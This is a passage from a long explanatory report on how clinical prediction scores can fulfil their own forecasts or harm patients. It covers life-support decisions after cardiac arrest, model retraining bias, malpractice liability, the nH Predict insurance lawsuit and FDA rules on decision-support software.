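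In van Amsterdam and colleagues' version of the example, radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, so the centre could have treated only the fast ones and kept survival at 55% with half as many treatments. The AUC would have stayed at 0.65. Judged by AUC, this much better policy would have looked worse than the harmful one.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model, used with a particular threshold, as harmful to a group if the group's expected outcome is worse than under the old treatment policy. They define it as self-fulfilling if its AUC after introduction is at least as high as before. Their main theorem is that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling.

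The proof covers a simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treat only the group whose prediction is above the threshold, so treatment changes for only one group. The AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move apart and falls if they move closer together.

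If the treatment never makes the outcome worse and doctors reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the model's AUC cannot fall. If doctors previously treated everyone and the treatment helped the patients who no longer receive it, the model is also harmful. Both results hold however well the model predicted outcomes in the old data, so even an excellent validation study does not protect patients from this kind of harm.

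Within this setting, the direction of the change in AUC shows whether the new policy helped or harmed, provided that one also knows the old policy:

| Old policy | New policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good prognosis | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good prognosis | Beneficial | Harmful |
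| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

The cancer centre belongs in the top row and the ward with the alert in the bottom one.

Another theorem concerns calibration. For any group of patients,

change in outcome rate = (share treated after − share treated before) × (rate with treatment − rate without)

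For the fast tumours, the change in outcome rate is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.20) = −0.20. If a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, each group's outcome rate must equal the same prediction both times, so the change must be zero. This is possible only if the group's treatment has not changed or the treatment does not affect the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

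That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. If the cancer centre had stopped treating the slow tumours, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but those patients would have avoided the side effects. The default palliative care referrals in Tennessee likewise seem to have reduced cancer treatment near the end of life without changing survival.

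Most scores take many values, and doctors have usually treated some patients and not others. The simple setting covers neither case, and Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave both to future work. They also used no patient data, so they show that harmful self-fulfilling models are possible but not how common they are. In their simulations, such models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

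The theorem also assumes that doctors always follow the threshold, which is unrealistic for an advisory score. If doctors at the cancer centre withheld radiotherapy from only 30 of the 100 patients with fast tumours, 34 would survive instead of 40 and the AUC would be 0.68. By not always following the score, the doctors would have prevented most of the harm. But few hospitals could distinguish a 0.03 rise in AUC from chance or from the effect of another change in care during the same period. Van Amsterdam and colleagues do not recommend their table for routinely evaluating new models.

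### Life support after cardiac arrest

Self-fulfilling predictions are most plausible in intensive care, where a poor prognosis can lead doctors to withdraw the treatment that keeps the patient alive. Most of the evidence concerns clinical judgement and tests of brain function, but computed scores raise the same problem.

Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, because the brain has gone without oxygen. Over the next few days, doctors assess the damage from reflexes, brain waves, the brain's response to nerve stimulation and a blood marker of nerve injury. If the prognosis is poor, they and the family may agree to withdraw life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) points out that no one can find out whether the prognosis was right once life support is withdrawn. Suppose a test gives 100 patients a poor prognosis and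 is wrong about 5 of them. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, they all die and the test seems to have been right every time.

These hidden errors can also distort research on new tests. Even if researchers hide a new algorithm's results from doctors so that it cannot influence care, the doctors still act on older tests. If a patient who would have recovered dies because an older test was wrong, the researchers count the new algorithm as right if it made the same mistake and wrong if it predicted recovery. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for one established test, which measures the brain's response to nerve stimulation. They also cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported keeping test results from the treating doctors.

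In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 international experts to judge how many patients who died might have recovered. The study included 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest, where doctors might also have limited treatment. Three or four experts reviewed each case and independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

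In 63.8% of the cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did. With a cut-off of 10%, these figures fall to 14.2% and 1.3%. The median estimate was below 1%. The 63.8% figure therefore depends on a very low cut-off and on the most optimistic of several opinions. However, the experts knew that the patients had died, and had gained their experience without finding out what happens when treatment continues. Either could have made them too pessimistic.

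The timing of withdrawals gives some reason for concern. Half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis happened within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered woke more than 91 hours after it. The patients who recovered generally had milder injuries, so this overlap does not show that any particular withdrawal was a mistake.

Researchers have tried several ways to separate the prediction from its effect:

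- They can count everyone who died after withdrawal as a correct prediction, but this assumes that doctors are never wrong.
- They can count all uncertain deaths as possible recoveries. In Elmer and colleagues' data, this would raise the share of good outcomes from 26% to 86%, which is too wide a range to guide anyone.
- They can leave these patients out, but the remaining patients are not typical of those whose prognosis doctors have to judge.
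- They can delay the prognosis. The protocol *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025) has an outside doctor assess patients who are still unconscious at 72 hours. This doctor does not know which treatment the patient received in the trial and makes no recommendation about withdrawal, although the treating team can still act on the prognosis.

The most informative approach is to follow patients whose treatment continued. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 such patients at eight German hospitals. All were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning moderate disability at worst.

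Single tests in the first week were sometimes wrong. Of 29 patients who later did well and had a reflex test that week, 5 (17%) lacked the pupil and corneal reflexes. Predictions were much more accurate when the researchers combined tests and waited longer. Of 15 patients with at least two unfavourable results in the first week, one had a good outcome. When the researchers used the latest results from the first two weeks, 16 patients had at least two unfavourable results, and none of them had a good outcome. Goetze and colleagues report that larger Korean and Italian studies, in settings where withdrawal had little or no influence, also found no false positives when two tests agreed.

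The German result comes from only 16 patients, so on its own it is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 21%. Fewer than a quarter of the patients who went on to have poor outcomes met the standard of two unfavourable results, so doctors often have to decide with weaker evidence. In another German study, *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* (2023), doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

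Goetze and colleagues also examined 39 patients whom they had excluded because treatment was withdrawn early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who had poor outcomes despite continued treatment. For example, 48% had no brain response to nerve stimulation, compared with 7% of the comparison group. Goetze and colleagues consider this evidence that treatment was not withdrawn too early. The evidence is weaker than it looks because doctors and families knew the test results. If bad results led them to withdraw treatment, the withdrawal group would include many patients with bad results even if such results sometimes wrongly predict a poor outcome.

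The two main studies also define recovery differently. Elmer and colleagues count a patient who wakes up but depends on others as a good outcome, while Goetze and colleagues count severe dependence as a poor one. A patient who woke up but remained severely dependent could therefore be consistent with both the experts' belief that recovery was possible and the German finding of no false positives.

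Careful testing over one to two weeks probably gives few patients a falsely hopeless prognosis. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (2021) reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients whose life support continued despite poor findings. Decisions made in the first few days, or based on a single test, carry a greater risk of this error.

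### Early decisions after brain haemorrhage

Doctors often use the ICH (intracerebral haemorrhage) score to estimate the prognosis of patients with bleeding in the brain. The score runs from 0 to 6 and combines the patient's age and level of consciousness with the size and location of the bleed. Massad, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, studied 12,426 patients in a Florida registry. Doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment from 12.7% of patients with scores of 0 to 2, 58.3% of those with 3 or 4, and 72.8% of those with 5 or 6. In the highest group, they withdrew it from half of all patients within 48 hours.

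Doctors withdrew treatment from 423 of the 581 patients with a score of 5 or 6. That leaves only 158 cases for studying how such patients do with continued treatment, and those patients may differ from the rest. Such records therefore offer little evidence about the natural course of the illness. The figures also do not show that the score caused the withdrawals, since a doctor who had never calculated it would still see a large bleed in an unconscious 85-year-old.

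Some evidence suggests that early pessimism affects survival. In *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) report that survival improved markedly at a British centre after it introduced a package of acute care for brain haemorrhage. They linked the improvement to fewer do-not-resuscitate orders in the first 24 hours. These orders rule out only resuscitation after the heart stops, so a large effect on survival would suggest that staff also gave patients who had them less of other kinds of care. However, other parts of the package could have contributed to the improvement.

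*Predictors of do-not-attempt-resuscitation decisions* (2023), a Swedish study, cites other studies that link early do-not-resuscitate orders to higher mortality and less active treatment. American guidelines changed in 2007 because of the effect on mortality, and now advise doctors to avoid these orders before the second full day in hospital. The sickest patients are the most likely to get an early order, so illness must explain at least part of the association.

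### Retraining on affected data

Hospitals often retrain a model on recent records when its accuracy declines. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show why this can go wrong. The original model estimates a patient's risk under the care patients received before the score was introduced. The retrained model estimates the risk after doctors have seen and acted on the original score. If the hospital then replaces the original score with the new one, the new score may be wrong because doctors are no longer acting on the original.

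One example is a drug that raises the risk of an emergency admission. The first model gives patients on the drug a high score, so doctors stop prescribing it and admissions fall. A new model trained on the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger. Doctors who trust the new model may start prescribing the drug again.

Repeated retraining can make predictions swing back and forth. Suppose a patient's risk is 30% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat anyone whose score is above 20%. The first model predicts 30%, so doctors treat, and the observed risk is 10%. The second model therefore predicts 10%, so doctors stop treating, the risk returns to 30%, and the third model predicts 30% again. Each model's predictions match the data used to build it but become wrong when doctors act on them.

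Predictions can also settle if doctors respond more gradually. Suppose that each percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough extra care to lower the actual risk by half a point. Starting from 30%, successive models predict 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, and eventually settle at 20%. This prediction is correct only because doctors respond to it. Without the extra care, the patient's risk would still be 30%, so a doctor who thought it was 20% would underestimate how much the care helps. If each point of predicted risk lowered the actual risk by a full point or more, the predictions would never settle.

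Liley and colleagues assume that a higher risk score leads to more care. When a poor prognosis leads to less care, as at the cancer centre, retraining does not reverse the prediction. The retrained model predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so doctors withhold treatment, and 20% survive.

A standard measure from the research on performative prediction would not expose this problem. Performative risk is a model's average error on the data that result from its own use:

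PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the model, D(θ) is the patients and outcomes that arise once the hospital uses it, and ℓ is the size of the error on each patient. The original model's squared error was 0.225 when everyone had radiotherapy, 0.205 once the centre used the model to restrict treatment, and 0.185 after recalibration. The error fell because death is easier to predict when more patients in the fast group die. A developer who minimised only this error would therefore prefer the harmful policy.

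Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, warn that AI could worsen this problem in end-of-life decisions by treating outcomes that earlier predictions influenced as new data. They propose giving those outcomes less weight. This would slow the feedback, but it would not show how untreated patients would have done with treatment.

### Predicting the outcome of a stated treatment

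A better remedy is a model that estimates the outcome under each treatment option, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. For a fast-growing tumour, such a model would predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it. For a slow-growing tumour, it would predict 70% either way. A doctor could then see that the patients with the worse prognosis have more to gain from radiotherapy. Acting on these predictions would also not make them wrong, because changing who gets treatment does not change what the treatment does for a given patient.

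The data are hard to get. Before the cancer centre introduced its model, it gave every patient radiotherapy, so its records contained nothing about survival without it. Where doctors have treated some patients and not others, researchers can compare the two groups, but only if the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. A patient's visible frailty, for example, may affect both but not be recorded. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but they have to be large and record patients' characteristics in detail.

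Liley and colleagues discuss several ways to keep an existing model up to date. One is a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom the hospital does not use the score, so that their outcomes show the risk without the score's influence. Another is to vary the intervention in a controlled way, and a third is to build the effect of earlier scores into the model. A hold-out set is simple, but its patients miss any benefit from the score.

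The conflict is sharpest for patients in a coma. To find out whether a hopeless prognosis is right, doctors would have to continue treatment despite good reason to believe that it would leave the patient severely disabled or permanently unconscious. Mertens and colleagues argue that doctors' duties to the patient usually weigh against this, even though stopping treatment means losing evidence that could make later patients' prognoses more accurate.

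## Liability, hospital targets and insurers

Clinicians may follow a score they don't believe. Even if a hospital or insurer leaves every decision to its staff, it can discourage them from disagreeing with the score by requiring written reasons, counting how often they depart from it, or tying appraisals and pay to the results. Fear of a lawsuit can have a similar effect, even if no manager intends it.

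### An unanswered score as evidence

If a patient dies after a doctor ignored a warning, the warning stays in the record with the time it appeared. The family's lawyer can then argue that the doctor knew of the danger or should have known.

Kaiser Permanente faced this problem before it introduced its early-warning system in northern California. *Piloting electronic medical record–based early detection of inpatient deterioration in community hospitals* (2016) describes the first two hospitals, where doctors saw the score on their own screens. The main legal worry was that displaying a score changes the clinical information in the chart. A doctor who failed to address the score might face a malpractice claim, and Kaiser might also be liable.

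Senior leaders let the pilot go ahead on condition that the team documented that it had taught clinicians how the system worked and linked the score to specific protocols approved by the hospital doctors. Leaders also wanted the team to be able to tell clinicians what to do when an alert appeared. As a result, the score came with an expected response. Doctors could still decide that a patient needed no action, but if they did nothing and didn't explain why, they would be ignoring a protocol as well as a score.

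Over about two years, the system scored 26,386 patients and produced 3,881 alerts for 1,413 of them, a manageable rate of about two a day at one hospital and four at the other. A hospital with a less selective threshold would build up a much longer record of unanswered warnings.

The pilot system could not track who had responded to an alert or where they had charted their response. The team wanted this feature and called it "very important because of medical legal reasons". Such a log could protect a doctor who examined the patient and had good reason to do nothing. It could also lead doctors to order tests mainly to have a response on record.

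### What mock jurors think

Decided malpractice cases that depend on a prognostic score are hard to find, so the best evidence on how jurors might react comes from experiments about radiologists who missed something on a scan.

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and others presented more than 1,300 American adults with two hypothetical lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. Some participants read a version without AI. Others read that an AI system had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some also learned how often the system was wrong.

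AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that study participants were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells such software, says that 72.9% of participants found the radiologist liable in that situation. The AI's finding increased blame less when participants were given the AI's error rates.

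Error rates could matter even more for prognostic scores. Most alerts from Epic's sepsis models were false, so a doctor who wrongly dismissed one could truthfully tell a jury that most such dismissals are right. This defence would depend on the hospital having measured the model's accuracy on its own patients, which gives hospitals a legal reason to measure it.

A 2026 follow-up tested whether the order in which a radiologist reads a scan and sees the AI's result affects how jurors judge liability. Nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Jurors were less inclined to find the radiologist liable in the second version, according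 to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The patient had the same brain damage in both versions, so jurors were responding to how the radiologist had worked. AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict the outcome of real cases, and that a second reading might not help if the AI also misses the abnormality.

In both experiments the doctor missed something. Neither tested a doctor who acted on a false alarm and harmed the patient with unnecessary treatment. A doctor who heard of these results would probably conclude that it is safer to act on a warning than to dismiss it, and might order more tests. The results may also apply poorly to prognosis. A scan can show that a doctor missed a bleed, but a patient's death does not prove that a doctor was wrong to accept a 15% risk of it.

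### Hospital targets and end-of-life care

Hospitals can also influence staff by rewarding a result that a score helps to produce. Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinicians claim HCA hospitals push patients into end-of-life care to boost metrics* summarises a June 2023 NBC News investigation of HCA Healthcare, an American company with 184 hospitals. Twenty-seven physicians and six nurses who worked or had worked at 16 HCA hospitals said the hospitals pushed palliative and hospice care to improve measures such as deaths in hospital, readmissions and length of stay.

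Staff said two of the hospitals used an algorithm called the vulnerability index to identify patients most likely to die soon. Patients who ranked high became candidates for palliative care. NBC also cited an internal document that recommended considering palliative care for "patients with prolonged length of stay". Deaths in hospital have been one of ten quality measures in the formula for top executives' incentive pay since 2021, according to financial filings.

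A hospital's in-hospital death rate could fall without any benefit to patients. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients die in hospital, a rate of 3%. If the hospital instead discharges ten of the 30 to hospice shortly before they die, and their deaths no longer count, the rate falls to 2% even though the same 30 people die. The transfer is right for a patient who wants hospice care, whatever it does to the statistics, so the rate alone can't show whether staff pressured anyone to accept it.

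HCA denied the claims. Its spokesman said that only a physician's independent judgement determined care, and that NBC had refused to help the company get patients' permission to discuss their cases. He declined to comment to NBC on the algorithm. The union SEIU published similar accusations on the same day, which HCA called propaganda based on a lawsuit that had been voluntarily dismissed. These remain allegations. An internal analysis showed that almost a third of palliative consultations at one HCA hospital led to hospice, but patients who get such consultations are often close to death, so the figure does not show whether the allegations are true.

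In *Debunking Hospice Myths Propagated by Recent News Story*, NHPCO, a trade body for hospices, declined to comment on HCA but said it had raised concerns about hospitals that press hospices to admit patients in their last hours. It had also asked the government to publish clear guidance on how the hospital mortality measure works.

A hospital can have a financial interest in a score like this even when no one accuses it of pressuring staff. Fierce Healthcare describes a six-month pilot at Newton-Wellesley Hospital in Massachusetts, where software suggested patients for palliative care. The hospital referred 3.7% of patients to hospice and estimated that a rate of 4.2% would mean 15 more referrals and savings of $411,825 a year, or about $27,000 per referral. The software recommended a consultation for 9% of 1,522 patients, about 137 people, and 40 patients had one, so staff do not seem to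 have treated its recommendations as orders. Staff rated 92% of the recommendations they reviewed as suitable, but they were asked only whether the patient could be a candidate for screening.

### The nH Predict forecast

Insurers have a more direct financial interest in how long care lasts. Private Medicare Advantage plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer keeps more if members use less care.

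naviHealth, which became part of UnitedHealth Group in 2020, manages post-acute care for such plans, including stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. Its nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will stay in the facility. It also forecasts how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home the patient will need, the risk of a return to hospital, and where similar patients went afterwards. This description comes from UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing.

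UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide. According to the filing, naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case against Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators do use its forecast to help set the date for reviewing a patient's stay, though they can choose another date.

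InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news outlet STAT of a stricter arrangement. Internal documents showed that managers had set a goal for clinical employees to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, adds that this was a target for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a 20-day forecast would have left a margin of about five hours. If it applied to the average over many patients, individual stays could have varied more.

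UnitedHealth's description and STAT's report could both be accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 patients are still in a facility on their forecast date. Without a target, coordinators refer 20 of them to a physician, who denies further care to half, so 10 lose coverage. With a target, coordinators refer 60, and the physician denies further care to only 40%, so 24 lose coverage. Denials more than double, even though no physician looked at the forecast and no coordinator denied anything. The coordinators' targets therefore matter as much as the physicians' independence.

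The review date could also affect coverage by itself. A patient with a forecast of 14 days may face a review ten days earlier than an equally ill patient with a forecast of 24 days, and so could lose coverage sooner.

### What the denial figures show

Senate investigators obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from three large insurers. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the insurer UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorisation requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Prior authorisation means approval before the patient enters a facility. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

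The documents also showed that UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of its reviews. In early 2021 it tested a model that made reviews faster and increased denials. In its minutes, the company attributed the increase to evidence the original reviewers had missed, which may be true. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. That use goes beyond planning a discharge, but the case was a sample and does not show how staff treated real patients.

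Another insurer, CVS, tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" for hospital and other inpatient admissions and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests. CVS called some of these approvals mistakes. Its choice of which errors to avoid was partly financial, whereas a hospital setting a threshold makes that choice partly on medical grounds.

None of this shows that nH Predict caused the denials, and some later figures suggest other causes. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited federal inspectors' data from June 2024. The company had denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers, yet UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for those facilities. It also says that coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation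 in May 2023, but the denial rate for skilled nursing facilities barely changed, from 12.6% in 2022 to 12.9% in June 2024. If UnitedHealth's account is right, it can deny many requests without the forecast. These figures cover only admissions, so they do not show whether the forecast shortens the stays of patients already in a facility.

In the same data, UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its nursing-facility denials that patients or their providers appealed. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so this does not mean that 99.7% of all denials were wrong. But for the patients whose denials were appealed, the first human review was a poor safeguard.

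The same caution applies to the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter traces the figure to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have re-examined the other 9,980 denials.

### The lawsuit in late 2026

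Patients and their families filed the suit in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny coverage.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had promised members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care. The court will consider whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, not whether any patient was entitled to more care.

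In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota settled a dispute over what evidence UnitedHealth must give the plaintiffs (*Order*, 2026). The company must hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions, and what savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth. It must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and physicians who made recommendations on post-acute care. UnitedHealth had offered these records only for physicians. It may withhold the tool's source code and data. The order does not decide whether the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

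In August 2026 UnitedHealth sought to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for plans without the promised review, and *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) says UnitedHealth's request came too late. They have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 under *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026).

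Potter reports that Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit. In a separate case, plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, a doctor formally made each decision but could not have considered the patient.

### Rules that require an individual judgement

In April 2023, the federal agency that runs Medicare issued a rule governing Medicare Advantage coverage from January 2024. Insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the member's own medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another suitable professional must review any denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. In guidance from February 2024, the agency added that insurers may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not end post-acute care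 based on that prediction alone.

Some states have similar laws for other kinds of insurance. Since January 2025, California has barred health plans from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. Arizona and Maryland passed related laws in 2025. These laws do little for Medicare Advantage members, because federal law overrides most state regulation of their plans.

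There is little evidence that the federal rule reduced denials. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was almost the same five months after the rule took effect as it had been in 2022. This compares one month with one year at one insurer, and the rate might have been higher without the rule. Comparable figures for the state laws do not seem to exist.

The rule probably won't have a large effect, since UnitedHealth says that physicians already made every denial individually. It requires a human judgement but does not stop an insurer from rewarding staff for reaching a particular result. Senate investigators recommended further rules to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing human reviewers. The same issue now arises outside private plans. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (Bair, 2026) describes a federal programme that combines AI with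 human clinical review for selected services in traditional Medicare.

### Telling pressure from error

When automation bias leads a clinician to misjudge a patient, better evidence or a second opinion may correct the mistake. But a coordinator who expects a bad appraisal when care runs longer than forecast may already know that the patient needs another week, so training them to question algorithms would achieve little while the target remained.

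Excessive trust and pressure to save money may also lead to different errors. A clinician who trusts a forecast too much will follow it whether it is too long or too short, while one under pressure to save money is likely to follow it more closely when it recommends less care. Finding no such difference would not rule out pressure, because a target that penalised long and short stays equally would not produce one.

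Staff who trust a score and staff who fear the consequences of departing from it will both agree with it most of the time, so a log of scores and decisions is not enough to tell them apart. Investigators would also need records of targets, appraisals, bonuses and disciplinary action, preferably from before and after the score was introduced. The Minnesota order covers much of this material from 2017 onwards, which includes the period before UnitedHealthcare's plans began using nH Predict in July 2019. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code, which would show how the tool makes forecasts but not what happened to employees who disagreed with them.

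Other useful records include how long each reviewer spent on a case, how often each coordinator referred patients near the forecast date, and what happened after appeals. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients won an appeal and were then denied the same or similar care again. Unless those patients had recovered in the meantime, repeated denials would be hard to explain as one clinician's honest mistake.

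## Laws that rely on a human decision-maker

Medicare's rule for insurers requires a human to review every denial based on medical necessity. American law exempts some medical software from device regulation because a clinician can check its advice. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, and EU data protection law restricts decisions made without real human involvement.

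A hypothetical deterioration alert makes these rules easier to compare. Every hour, the software reads each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and orders. It pages a nurse if it predicts at least a 10% chance of death or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. The vendor's accuracy figures are inflated because the model uses tests that doctors order once they are already worried. At this hospital, the model also underestimates the risk for patients under 40. After a year of false alarms, the nurses close most pages without seeing the patient.

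### The American test for medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and can require evidence from a manufacturer before a device goes on sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

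- It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- Its purpose is to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and so avoid relying primarily on them.

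The last condition substitutes the clinician's judgement for the FDA's. But it depends on what the developer intends the software to let clinicians do, so the developer doesn't have to prove that clinicians actually review anything. The FDA recommends that developers give clinicians a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, and point out any values missing for the patient. It adds that some developers may need to run usability tests. Clinicians can still follow wrong advice when they have an explanation, as many did in the heatmap experiment.

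The FDA's interpretation of the conditions partly allows for this. Its September 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, treated risk scores for a specific disease or condition, as well as time-critical alarms, as specific outputs rather than recommendations. Many prognostic scores therefore counted as devices even though doctors were free to ignore them.

The agency cited automation bias, arguing that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than a list of options, and that in an emergency they have no time to consider other information. The evidence on lists is mixed. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a wrong first choice more often when it came with four alternatives. The argument about urgency is plausible but has little direct evidence.

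### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 without seeking public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Software that gives a single output still fails the condition on recommendations, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

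One of the agency's examples is a tool that predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Another estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Developers can now expect to sell such scores without FDA review. This is an enforcement policy, though, and Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute.

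The revised guidance drops the claim that a single answer encourages automation bias but keeps the claim about urgency. The FDA now treats urgency as a reason a clinician cannot independently review the advice, rather than as a reason the advice is not a recommendation. Covington concludes that the overall approach to time-critical software has not changed. A tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is therefore still a device that the FDA means to oversee.

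The agency has not defined "time-critical", so it is unclear whether the term covers some scores. For example, the RISKINDEX from the Maastricht trial predicts death within 31 days, which seems too long to be time-critical, but doctors saw the score in an emergency department.

One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and alerts a professional when a patient is deteriorating. The agency says this software fails all four conditions for exemption. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is also a device, and a nurse's freedom to ignore the alerts doesn't exempt either kind of software.

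But an alert can count as a device even if the FDA has never examined it. The guidance is not binding, and its effect depends on whether developers apply for clearance and what the FDA does if they don't. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced the first FDA clearance of a continuous AI sepsis monitor, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. If that was the first, hospitals had already used Epic's sepsis model for about eight years without one.

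Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports his view that these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

If the vendor of the hypothetical alert applied for clearance, FDA staff could uncover the inflated accuracy by asking whether the figures included scores from after doctors had begun to act. The staff would be less likely to notice the problem with patients under 40, which might not appear in data from other hospitals. They could hardly foresee that the nurses would stop responding. If the alert qualified for the exemption, nobody at the FDA would look for any of these faults.

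### The disclosure rule and its removal

In a separate federal rule, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) required vendors to tell users how their predictive tools were built. ONC's certification programme for electronic record systems is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to National Law Review.

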